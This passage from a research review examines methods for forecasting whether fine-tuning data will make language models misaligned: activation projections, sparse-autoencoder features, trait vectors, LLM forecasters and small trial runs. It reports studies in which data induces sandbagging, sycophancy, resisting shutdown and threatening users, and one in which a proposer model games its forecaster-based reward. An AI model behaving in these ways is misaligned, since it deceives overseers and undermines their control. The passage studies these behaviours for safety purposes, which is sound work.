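| Reagan, 256 examples | 3.0% | 5.8% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 10.0% | 98.4% |
| Instructions, no safety topics | 40.4% | 41.0% | 40.8% | 46.9% | 52.1% | 1.1% | 44.9% |
| Instructions on safety topics | 48.0% | 46.0% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

For the instruction datasets, the published forecasts are 52.1% and 47.3%. In both cases α = 1 would have given a forecast closer to the outcome, so the researchers evidently didn't pick the closest value for these datasets. They seem to have followed the appendix and taken the highest rate in the range. A forecaster could apply that rule before a run, but it can never give a forecast below the starting rate, because the range includes α = 0, where the model is unchanged. For New York City, the forecast could only be 75.8% or higher.

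Choosing α and the number of examples with hindsight would not have made the Reagan forecast accurate either. In sweeps with between 4 and 256 examples, no value of α gave more than 21.4%, and the model begins to produce nonsense at α = 3. Adding an average to the activations apparently can't reproduce the effect of updating the weights over three passes through 8,747 examples.

In the row for safety topics, subtracting the data's average raised the unsafe rate about as much as adding it did, so the rise at α = 2 may have little to do with what the data teaches. In the paper, predicted changes below a threshold also count as no prediction, and the threshold varies by model and task. An approver would have to set both α and the threshold before seeing any results.

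MDF also did poorly at ranking datasets by their effect on safety. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the two instruction datasets and two sets of computer code, one secure and one insecure. All four raised the unsafe rate, as MDF predicted, but its two highest forecasts were for the two datasets that raised it least. The rank correlation was −0.6. With only four datasets and 200 attack prompts, this could easily be chance, but it is not evidence that MDF can rank datasets.

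Every example in the preference datasets carried the hidden signal, and the researchers acknowledge that a mixture would be harder. If only 5% of the examples carry a signal, it makes up 5% of the average, and raising α amplifies the other 95% just as much. The projection difference is better suited to mixtures because it scores each example separately.

### Comparing chosen and rejected answers

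Much of the data that shapes an AI assistant is preference data, in which each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. An algorithm such as direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) forecast what a model will learn from such data. Their baseline is the rejected response, which is already in the data, whereas the projection difference uses the model's own response.

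They describe responses with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many features correspond to something recognizable, such as refusals or religious texts. Since single features can be too narrow, the researchers group those that tend to occur together. For each pair of responses, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging over a group of features gives u, and the forecast for a cluster of similar training pairs B is

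Δ = (mean of u inside B) − (mean of u outside B)

The second term removes differences that are common across the whole dataset. For example, chosen responses may be longer, and longer text activates more features of every kind.

The test used Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset from the Olmo project. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Dolci's example answers, made forecasts from its preference data, then ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes across groups of features. A second version of the method makes narrower forecasts, such as how responses to physics questions will change, and its predictions explained 58% of the variance. The prompt types it covers often make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effect on the model is small and hard to measure.

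These are impressive figures for a forecast made before training. The method also flags behaviors to worry about, so nobody has to list them first. But the 90% figure is for features rather than behavior a user would see, and the test prompts came from Dolci itself. It therefore provides little evidence about what the model will do in situations unlike its training data, where emergent misalignment appears.

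Bhalla and colleagues did follow up several forecasts with behavioral tests. Their method had flagged examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did resist harmful requests less well. The same thing happened in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The narrower version pointed to four other problems:

- flattering users who propose speculative physics
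- writing fan fiction with questionable content
- recognizing which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented

All four increased after DPO. The researchers picked these cases because they were striking, so four out of four is not a hit rate.

The fan fiction case shows how a forecast from one dataset can miss part of the cause. After the researchers removed the relevant examples from the preference data, DPO still made the behavior somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from the earlier fine-tuning stage. They suggest that the earlier stage had already taught the behavior and that other preference examples on related subjects strengthened it. An approver would therefore need to examine all stages of the training recipe together, including those the model has already completed.

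The paper also uses features and probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept in activations) to change what the model learns, for example by subtracting a concept's score from the reward. This worked fairly well for refusals. For three of the four problems listed, the best intervention gave no statistically significant improvement, so correctly predicting a problem does not always provide a way to fix it.

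### Data can activate a direction without teaching it

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) shows that data can activate a direction linked to bad behavior without reliably teaching that behavior. The researchers found features that control emergent misalignment in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made an aligned model misaligned in up to 62% of its answers. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did.

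Only the format had changed. Perhaps a model learns about a character when it trains on a story, but learns how to respond when it trains on answers. The projection difference should handle this better than a raw activation score because it compares responses to the same prompt. Plain documents have no prompt, so it is not obvious how to apply the method to them.

A gradient shows more directly how the data will change the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) computed only the first training step for several datasets on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then calculated how much that step would raise the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Across groups of test prompts, the predicted change had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual change, even after 375 steps.

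This forecast mostly identifies which test prompts are easy to move, whatever the dataset. It is much worse at telling dangerous datasets from safe ones. The score measures how well the first step lines up with misalignment. Harmless chat data scored 0.0233 and insecure code scored 0.0192, so an approver who ranked datasets by this score would have worried more about the chat data. Insecure code whose link to the prompts Nadaf had destroyed scored highest, at 0.0316.

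The reading did better when the content was held fixed. Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material for a security course, and the insecure version pushed harder toward misalignment on 69% of the groups of prompts. But the order was reversed when a language model judged free-form answers after training. It rated 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned for the insecure versions and 4.5–8.0% for the educational ones. These results all come from one model, in which the judged effects were weak.

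Forecasts from activations also don't account for the training objective. According to *Objective Matters* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed almost no drift in "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) after training on math problems with a penalty for departing from its original outputs. Other objectives on the same problems produced more drift. The projection difference depends only on the data and the starting model, so it would be the same with or without the penalty.

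### Whether trait directions last through training

A forecast along a persona vector also depends on the vector representing the same trait in the finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this over the longest span so far, extracting vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, and they could still steer the fully trained assistant.

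The early directions clearly but loosely resemble the late ones. The cosine between the first vector for a trait and the one at the end of pretraining is about 0.3, while two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0. Most of the change in direction happens early in pretraining, which is encouraging for forecasts about fine-tuning, since fine-tuning starts from the end of pretraining. The traits don't all form at once, and humor had barely appeared even by the end of pretraining.

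The results were similar for a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors extracted before pretraining reached 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the final assistant. This is a problem because evil is the trait an approver would most want to track.

Directions also seem to persist through fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven trait directions, including honesty and power-seeking, from each of four models before fine-tuning. Every ten steps, they measured how far the model had moved along each direction. They then used a regression fitted to earlier runs to flag checkpoints with more than 6% misaligned answers. On three datasets not used to fit the regression, it had an AUROC of 0.989 and missed 1.8% of such checkpoints.

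This method monitors a run already under way by measuring the model's activations at checkpoints, so its accuracy is not evidence of how well anyone could have predicted the drift from the data. It does show that directions from the old model remain informative in the new one. The total amount of drift was less informative. Two runs of the same Llama model had moved equally far along the main axis of drift, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Only the full profile of seven traits distinguished them. The researchers also expect the regression to need recalibration when the training method changes.

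Training can also weaken a direction's effect. Bhalla and colleagues tried to make a model refuse more harmful requests by steering it along a refusal direction during DPO, on data that partly taught the opposite. Afterward, steering along that direction had less effect. The drop was smaller, but still present, when they extracted the direction again from the trained model. They suggest that the model had learned to bypass the intervention. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't create the same incentive, so this result matters mainly for methods that use such directions during training.

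The procedure can fail to produce a vector for some traits because it needs the current model to display the trait on request, and a model with thorough safety training may refuse. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard procedure fails in this way. The paper recovered a missing vector by taking it from a related, fine-tuned version of the model. A forecaster may therefore need a model that already shows a bad trait in order to predict whether new data would teach it.

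## Language models that read a dataset and forecast its effects

A language model that reads the dataset as text doesn't need the starting model's weights, so outsiders can also use it to make forecasts about commercial models. It can apply knowledge of earlier fine-tuning experiments and explain its forecasts in plain language. So far, frontier models forecast badly when simply asked for a probability, but they are useful as part of a system that also uses records of past runs.

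### Why examples in a prompt don't work like training

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. This suggests a way to preview fine-tuning with little compute. A researcher can put part of the dataset in the prompt, add a test question, and treat the answer as a prediction of what the fine-tuned model would say.

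Putting training examples in a model's prompt can give a reasonable preview of fine-tuning when the test question resembles the examples. The preview is much less reliable for unrelated questions, which are the ones that matter for emergent misalignment. In some experiments, fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment or subliminal learning, but putting the same kind of examples in the prompt did not.

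There are several likely reasons why showing a model examples in a prompt can affect it differently from fine-tuning on them. A model that sees insecure code in its prompt can treat it as a pattern for coding requests and still answer a history question as usual, whereas fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for history. A prompt may hold a hundred examples, while a fine-tuning run may go through thousands of them several times. Cloud and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning also depends on a weight update that pulls the student toward the teacher, which doesn't happen when the student reads the teacher's numbers in a prompt.

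Training a model to forecast can make its forecasts more accurate. In one trial, a model read bad advice on one subject, such as careers, and a question about another, such as investments. It was trained to give the answer that a copy fine-tuned on the career advice had given. After training on 2,500 pairs of subjects, a model with four billion parameters predicted the level of misalignment on new subjects better than simple averages did, but a model with half a billion parameters did not. A person could have guessed most of these results, because bad advice on one subject led to bad advice on another, and attempts to produce more surprising generalization in small models failed.

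A forecaster can also read the examples as evidence, without imitating them, and estimate how likely a given change is. Chen and colleagues test this approach.

### When a failure counts as having emerged

Each question in AlignmentForecastBench combines one of 17 target models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, which range from sycophancy and hallucination to power-seeking and sabotage. The datasets come in three kinds:

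- Ten contain answers that subtly show one failure in one subject. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and GPT-5 checked that the failure was present and that a safety reviewer would probably miss it. In one of these datasets, the assistant plays down its coding ability and gives underdeveloped solutions, which is known as sandbagging.
- Six contain verified answers to factual questions on subjects such as astronomy and law, and serve as harmless controls.
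- Sixteen come from Dolci and UltraChat, two real collections of fine-tuning data. In ten of these, the researchers replaced 10–50% of the examples with ones that show a failure.

Each failure mode has 200 multiple-choice questions, and the target model answers each question 20 times before fine-tuning and 20 times after. The rise in misaligned answers then has to pass two tests.

The first is a paired Wilcoxon test. It takes the change on each question, ranks the changes by size, and checks whether the rises outweigh the falls by more than chance would explain. With 200 questions, an average rise of only half a percentage point can pass. The second test therefore requires the average rise to exceed

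τ = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes that the six harmless datasets cause in the same model. The researchers choose K for each model so that harmless datasets pass at most about 5% of the time. Suppose harmless fine-tuning raises a model's sycophancy by 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 3. The threshold is then 1.3 points, so a rise from 3% to 4% doesn't count, but a rise from 3% to 5% can.

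A positive case can therefore be a small change. Excluding the harmless datasets, about 15% of positive cases involve a rise of less than one percentage point. Removing these cases from the test set hardly changes the best forecaster's score, so they don't explain its success. But a forecast of "emergence" doesn't imply that the model will be dangerous.

Chen and colleagues tested the forecasters on held-out models and datasets. The forecasters could learn from the 12 weaker target models and had to make predictions for the five strongest, which include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on nine datasets that were not used for fitting. This imitates the situation of an approver who has records from older models and must judge a stronger one. The test had 426 cases, of which 95 were positive.

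Six of the nine datasets are versions of UltraChat, and the other three cover sandbagging in coding, sycophancy in business advice and harmless health questions. The 426 cases therefore come from only about four independent sources, so they test forecasting on new datasets less well than their number might suggest.

### How well each forecaster did

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
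| Same 22% forecast every time | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Target model forecasting its own behavior | 0.448 | – |
| Best of 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.653 | – |
| Inkling, an open model, before training on the task | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on written reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes alone | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Past frequency of the failure mode alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
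| Frontier models shown results from weaker models | 0.72–0.76 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol given four summary signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Chen and colleagues asked frontier models directly for a forecast, giving each one the definition of the failure, ten sample questions, 100 training examples, a description of the target model, its failure rate before fine-tuning, and the two-test rule in words. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, while the weakest models ranked cases no better than chance. Showing the models more of the data doesn't seem to help. When Chen and colleagues checked two models on a smaller set of cases, Brier scores were best with 100 examples and slightly worse with 200 or 350.

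The target models did slightly worse than chance when they forecast the effects of their own training. This is weak evidence that they lack special insight into how their weights would respond to training, because they are less capable than the frontier forecasters and may just be bad at forecasting.

Results from weaker models helped much more. Three frontier models had AUROCs of 0.57–0.64 without them and 0.72–0.76 with a table of how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model in the table. To get the same information, an approver would have to do at least one small proxy run, which might itself produce a misaligned model.

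Chen and colleagues also trained Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, to forecast. Training on outcomes improved its forecasts, but training on its own written reasoning did not. The comparison was uneven because the researchers kept only reasoning that led to a good forecast. Inkling rarely predicted that a failure would emerge, so they kept reasoning for 87% of the cases where no failure emerged but only 34% of the cases where one did. This left too few examples of failures in the training set.

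A baseline that forecasts each failure mode from its past frequency, without looking at the dataset, beat every model asked directly. Some failures emerge far more often than others, so a forecaster can rank many cases correctly by knowing which are common. But the baseline gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, such as sycophancy, so its AUROC within any one mode is exactly 0.5. A forecaster can therefore reach an overall AUROC of 0.713 without being able to tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

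### The decomposed forecaster

The best system has language models read the data and a logistic regression turn their findings into a probability. It uses four signals:

- α, the share of past training runs in which the failure mode emerged.
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes toward that failure. GPT-5, which can search and sample the dataset, typically reads 100–200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a report of up to 200 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the report with some of the raw examples and gives a score from 0 to 100. The system averages five such scores.
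- B, the highest γ score the dataset receives for any failure mode. It measures how strongly the data pushes toward misbehavior in general.
- b, how often the target model picks the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

The regression expresses each signal as a number of standard deviations from its average and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), with s = −1.97 + 0.96α + 2.40B − 0.50γ − 0.19b

The forecast is 12% if all four signals are average. It rises to 48% if B and γ are one standard deviation above average, and to 71% if α is also one standard deviation above average. It falls to 2% if B and γ are one standard deviation below average and the other two signals are average.

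B and γ have a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can't separate their effects, and the negative weight on γ doesn't mean that pushing coherently toward a failure makes it less likely. Removing γ leaves the AUROC about the same. The large weight on B is what we would expect from emergent misalignment, and B has a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerge.

Reading the dataset improves the forecasts moderately. Without B and γ, the two signals that depend on the dataset's contents, the system has an AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.797 for all four signals in the same setup. When Chen and colleagues compared only cases with the same failure mode, the AUROC was 0.700 without B and γ and 0.792 with all four signals. The 0.700 mostly reflects differences between target models, because within a failure mode α is constant and b varies only with the target model. None of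 these figures holds both the target model and the failure mode fixed, as an approver would when comparing two datasets for one planned run.

The system also has little information about the target model. Three of its four signals are the same for every model, and the fourth has a small effect that may not be real. Chen and colleagues describe the system as mostly an estimate of how hazardous a dataset is. Yet they estimate that the dataset accounts for about 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 19%, and the particular combination of the two for up to 40%. Similarly, Schreiber and Goldstein found that one dataset of insecure code misaligned some models and not others.

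The system's Brier score is a little over a fifth lower than that of the constant 22% forecast. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases almost as well as the system, but its Brier score was worse than the constant forecast's because its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

On a version of the test set in which half of the cases were positive, the system was right 69.7% of the time. If it is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, then out of 100 ordinary test cases it would catch about 15 of the 22 failures and raise about 24 false alarms, so only about two in five of its warnings would be correct. This may be reliable enough to decide which datasets need closer inspection, but not to approve or reject a run.

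The result doesn't depend on this choice of test models and datasets. Across 200 random splits that also held out both models and datasets, the median AUROC was 0.82, with a range of 0.71–0.90. More records of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since performance levels off at about 1,000 training cases.

All of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning (training a model to reproduce example answers) on datasets of 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning, pretraining and much larger datasets remain untested. The system also relies on what a reader can see in the text, so it would probably miss subliminal learning.

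### Using forecasts to remove training examples

A warning is more useful if it helps the developer fix the data. Chen and colleagues mixed 500 harmless examples with 250 sycophantic and 250 sandbagging ones, then asked a language model to remove the bad ones. On its own, the model found only 2% of the sandbagging examples. Rewording the instructions raised this to 9%, and adding the forecaster's findings raised it to 21%, which still left most of the sandbagging examples undetected.

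They then used forecasts to clean 1,000 examples from UltraChat, all of which had passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The process removed 244 examples. For comparison, the researchers also removed 244 at random. The table shows the average rise in misaligned multiple-choice answers after fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Target model | All data | Forecast-based removal | Random removal |
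|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On each of these models, forecast-based removal beat keeping all the data, but on GPT-4.1 random removal did even better. The differences are mostly a fraction of a point. Random removal also doubled the effect on Qwen3.5-4B, which is hard to explain unless results vary a lot from run to run. The error bars don't capture that variation because they reflect the choice of test questions, not the training seed.

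The benefit was clearer when the data contained more sycophantic answers. When they made up 10% of the data, removing data based on the forecasts reduced the rise in misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron.

Removing data based on forecasts has no clear benefit in open-ended conversations. The researchers tested this with Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool in which one model holds long conversations with the target and another grades how concerning the target's behavior is, from 1 to 10. GPT-4.1 averaged 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after training on all the data, and 2.91 after training on the data left by forecast-based removal. Each version had 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns, and the difference between the two fine-tuned versions was indistinguishable from zero. In shorter audits of up to 10 turns, the cleaned data gave a slightly worse result than the full data.

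Chen and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the forecaster judges whole datasets while the filter judges single examples. The other is that the forecaster learned from multiple-choice results, which may not carry over to conversation. If the second is correct, the main result, an AUROC of 0.801, would also partly measure how well the forecaster predicts results specific to the multiple-choice format.

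### Predicting benchmark scores with TuneAhead

Forecasts of performance are much more advanced than forecasts of misbehavior. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) predicts a fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. It computes 24 numbers for each proposed run and feeds them to a regression built from decision trees, rather than having a language model read the data and predict the score.

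Fourteen of the numbers describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how well a reference model predicts the text. The other ten come from the first 100 steps of training and include how steadily the loss falls and how large the gradients are. TuneAhead therefore needs a short trial run, which took about eight minutes on average.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times and tested the predictions on 370 of those runs. The root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.47 percentage points, and 95% of predictions were within three points of the true score. Using only the dataset's properties raised the error to 3.50 points, and using only the trial run raised it to 3.38.

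These errors are small partly because the outcomes differ so much, and it is easier to spot a run that will break the model than to choose between two sound recipes. The reported fit implies a standard deviation of about 17 points across runs, and some runs badly damaged the model. One of these scored only 20.2%, but the score rose to 48.7% after the researchers removed duplicates and outliers and lowered the learning rate.

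The accuracy also depends on records of past runs from the same starting model. Luo and colleagues collected 400 runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 450 on Qwen2-0.5B, fitted a separate predictor to each set, and got errors of 5.02 and 3.75 points. They say a substantially different model may need its own set of past runs.

They also warn against using TuneAhead as a safety filter, since it doesn't assess what a model would learn from the data. A dataset of fluent, varied but dishonest answers could produce a smooth loss curve and a good MMLU score. The same method could in principle predict a measured trait, but misalignment can appear late in training, as Schreiber and Goldstein saw with DeepSeek-V3.1, so the trial run might end too early to detect it.

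### Predicting the results of AI experiments

Language models can also forecast which of two research ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, along with their results on the same benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it consult summaries of earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the winner 77% of the time.

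Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other frontier models of the time scored around 50%. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it picked the winner both times, so independent coin flips would have scored 25%. Wen and colleagues are therefore a little harsh in describing the models' scores as no better than guessing. Training on past results still produced a large gain. As with Inkling, training worked when it used outcomes but not when it used the model's own reasoning.

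The comparison with people is less certain. On 45 pairs from language research, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points. On 33 unpublished ideas, the system scored 63.6%, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Ye and colleagues' DSSE-1 allows a more relevant comparison, between people and models that read datasets.

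Training on past results may matter more than model size. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, got a similar benefit by putting past results in the prompt. They collected 2,653 experiments in nine settings, including pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and had Claude Opus 5 predict how much a proposed change, such as a new learning-rate schedule, would improve the model. In five of the settings, showing it earlier results from the same setting raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual gains from 0.51 to 0.77. Results from other settings helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 across five pretraining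 settings.

The records mattered more than the choice of model or the amount of reasoning. In one pretraining setting, the weakest of 13 models given records did slightly better than the strongest model without them. When given records, Claude Opus 5 reached a correlation of 0.89 with little reasoning, but without them it reached at most 0.65, however much it reasoned. In the reinforcement learning setting, where the model learned to write code, 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

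These prompts give the model the results of earlier training runs on other models, and it has to generalize from them. This differs from the use of in-context learning that fails to imitate fine-tuning. An approver could give a forecaster the same kind of record of how earlier runs affected misbehavior, which is roughly what Chen and colleagues did with results from weaker models.

The history of past runs given to a forecaster should include failures. *MLE-World (2026)* describes a language model that predicts the output of machine-learning programs without running them. The model's training data includes failed attempts because a predictor trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, where a good prediction is most useful.

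A forecaster's good record on past experiments can also stop being informative once another system starts optimizing against its predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.8-27B to propose better ways to train language models. Running every proposal would have taken too much compute, so another model, GPT-6 Sol, predicted each proposal's gain from the results of 100 past experiments, and the predictions served as the reward.

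When the 100 records stayed fixed, the forecaster initially ordered 72% of pairs of new proposals correctly. After 128 training steps, it ordered only 37% correctly, which is worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to make the kinds of proposals that the forecaster overrated. For example, the forecaster predicted a clear gain from one change to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, for a small model called NanoChat. The change made the model worse, but by step 64 it appeared in 79% of the proposals for NanoChat.

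Lin and colleagues mostly prevented this by periodically running the proposals that the forecaster rated highest and adding the results to its records. Accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%, and the share of NanoChat proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. Running the same number of randomly chosen proposals led to smaller real gains, probably because random selection often missed the errors that the proposer was about to exploit.

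## Datasets with hidden side effects and small trial runs that reveal them

Chen and colleagues tested their forecasters on nine datasets, which is too few to estimate how often a careful reader would miss a dangerous one. Ye and colleagues, from the research organization Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built a much larger collection, DSSE-1, of 6,575 datasets that read like ordinary fine-tuning data. Each one makes a model trained on it more likely to show a behavior the data isn't about. They also used DSSE-1 to test an alternative to reading the data, which is to fine-tune a small model on it and see how the model behaves.

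### Ordinary-looking data with an unrelated effect

DSSE-1 covers eight behaviors: recommending self-harm, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, answering like someone from the nineteenth century, losing composure when criticized, recommending academic careers over industry, and siding with a superior alien civilization against humanity. An automated search found the datasets, and most of them contain 150 requests with answers.

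To test whether a dataset induces a behavior, Ye and colleagues fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B on it and give the model 75 to 96 test prompts. Most of the prompts don't mention the behavior. For drunk driving, many ask how to enjoy a commute or unwind after work. A language model grades each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly it shows the behavior. Ye and colleagues count the dataset as inducing the behavior only if the average score exceeds the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the model's average before fine-tuning and at least three answers score above zero.

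In one dataset, users ask what to cook with a rotisserie chicken, how to replace cumin in taco meat and why we carry the one in addition, and the assistant gives friendly, sensible answers. Training on this dataset raised the model's drunk-driving score from 0.10 to 0.22, and 27 of the trained model's 80 answers showed at least a trace of the behavior. When three language models read the dataset and had to choose its effect from a list of eight behaviors, none chose drunk driving.

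Many of the effects are weaker than this. After the model was trained on another set of everyday questions, about thin sauces, printers and the Hagia Sophia, 5 of its 80 answers at least hinted at encouraging self-harm. A tester who used only 20 of those 80 prompts, chosen at random, would have had a 23% chance of seeing none of the five.

### What readers could predict

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict which of eight behaviors a dataset would produce, using 64 datasets, eight for each behavior. Each researcher read eight datasets, plus a ninth that openly showed a behavior and served as an attention check. Four failed the check, which left 21 researchers and 168 predictions. The researchers first saw ten examples from each dataset and could open the rest. They typically spent 2.6 minutes on each dataset.

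With eight options, a random guess has a 12.5% chance of naming the behavior the search targeted. After the study, Ye and colleagues found that all 64 datasets also induced at least one other behavior. To find out which, they retrained Qwen3-1.7B twice on each dataset and counted a behavior if it appeared both times. They accepted any of these behaviors as a correct answer. On average, about four of the eight options were correct, so a random guess would be right about half the time.

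The table gives the results under both ways of scoring. The last row is a simple comparison that follows from the paper's counts.

| Reader | Named any induced behavior | Named the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| 21 researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at its "xhigh" reasoning effort | 86% | 57% |
| Always answering "resisting shutdown" | at least 67% | 12.5% |

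The researchers probably beat chance, but not by much. Their margin was 13 points under the generous scoring and 8 under the strict one, each with a 95% interval about 14 points wide. They were also right more often when they felt more confident, so they had some sense of when they were guessing.

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, but the 86% overstates how much it learned from the data. It made 192 predictions, three for each dataset. It named the intended behavior in 110 of them, and another 44 counted as correct because it answered "resisting shutdown", a behavior that 43 of the 64 datasets induced. Ye and colleagues think this effect is so common because fine-tuning makes the trained model engage with questions about shutdown that it used to answer with a standard disclaimer. If so, the effect comes from fine-tuning in general, and someone who predicted it every time would have beaten the researchers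 without reading the datasets. The strict score of 57%, which counts only the intended behavior, is better evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could tell what a particular dataset would do.

Both percentages cover only the 64 datasets, which Ye and colleagues chose to span a range of difficulty, so neither is a hit rate for the whole collection. For 20% of the datasets in the full collection, all three language models used as auditors (GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol) missed the intended behavior. Three independent random guesses would all miss 67% of the time. The smaller auditors were more accurate than the largest on some kinds of dataset.

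People and language models tend to find the same datasets hard. The researchers scored 24 points above chance on datasets that all three auditors had identified and 5 points above chance on those that all three had missed. (One sentence in the paper reverses these figures, but the rest of the analysis supports this order.) The researchers also did worse on the most natural-looking datasets.

An approver has a harder task than these auditors, who knew that each dataset had one of eight side effects and couldn't answer "none". In a more realistic version, Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset and listed up to four possible effects in its own words. Its best guess matched the intended behavior fully for 19% of the datasets, partly for 37%, and weakly or not at all for the other 44%.

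Some of these misses are unfair to the auditor, which may have named a real effect other than the intended one. Ye and colleagues checked this on 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1, a later release that covers 18 behaviors. All three auditors missed the intended behavior for 44% of these datasets, and for 28%, none of them named any behavior that the data induced.

### From a small model to a larger one

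A trial run can reveal a dataset's effect even if nobody understands the cause. It can take less than an hour, as it did for the 14-billion-parameter model that Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned. Its usefulness depends on whether a larger model reacts in the same way.

To test whether the effects transfer to other models, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned five more on every dataset in DSSE-1: Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B. They counted an effect as transferred if the model's score rose above the upper end of its confidence interval from before fine-tuning.

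| Datasets | Share that transferred |
|---|---|
| All, to each of the Llama models | over 90% |
| All, to Qwen3-14B | 82% |
| All, to all five models | 72% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, to all five | 85% |
| Drunk driving, to all five | 55% |
| Identified by all three auditors, to all five | 84% |
| Missed by all three auditors, to all five | 53% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the side effects are largely properties of the data rather than of one model, and the results support this for small and medium-sized models. The trial is least dependable for the datasets that auditors miss, where an approver would need it most, but a warning that holds on five other models 53% of the time is still much better than no warning. The datasets that auditors miss may tend to have weaker effects, which would be both harder to recognize and less likely to transfer.

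The transfer rates are probably too high. While preparing DSSE-1.1, Ye and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data alone pushed some behaviors above the threshold, so some of the transfers may reflect what almost any fine-tuning does to a model. For the later release, they trained 40 models on random samples of ordinary data and required a dataset's score to exceed those models' average by three standard deviations, much as Chen and colleagues did with their harmless datasets. Other trial runs should use a similar threshold.

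A more basic limitation is that DSSE-1 includes only datasets that had already changed the behavior of Qwen3-1.7B. Its transfer rates therefore show how often a behavior change in the small model also appears in a larger one, but not how often a larger model picks up a behavior that the small one never displayed. An approver needs that second rate when a small trial shows no side effects.

The test models also trained only on the suspicious examples. In practice, 150 such examples might be part of a dataset of many thousands, and the study doesn't show whether they would still have an effect or whether a trial would detect it. Each test conversation was a single question and answer.

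### Effects that disappear on retraining

A trial can also miss an effect by chance. Ye and colleagues retrained Qwen3-1.7B on the 540 datasets from DSSE-1.1 and applied the stricter threshold again. Only 66% of the datasets passed a second time, and 75% passed the older, easier test.

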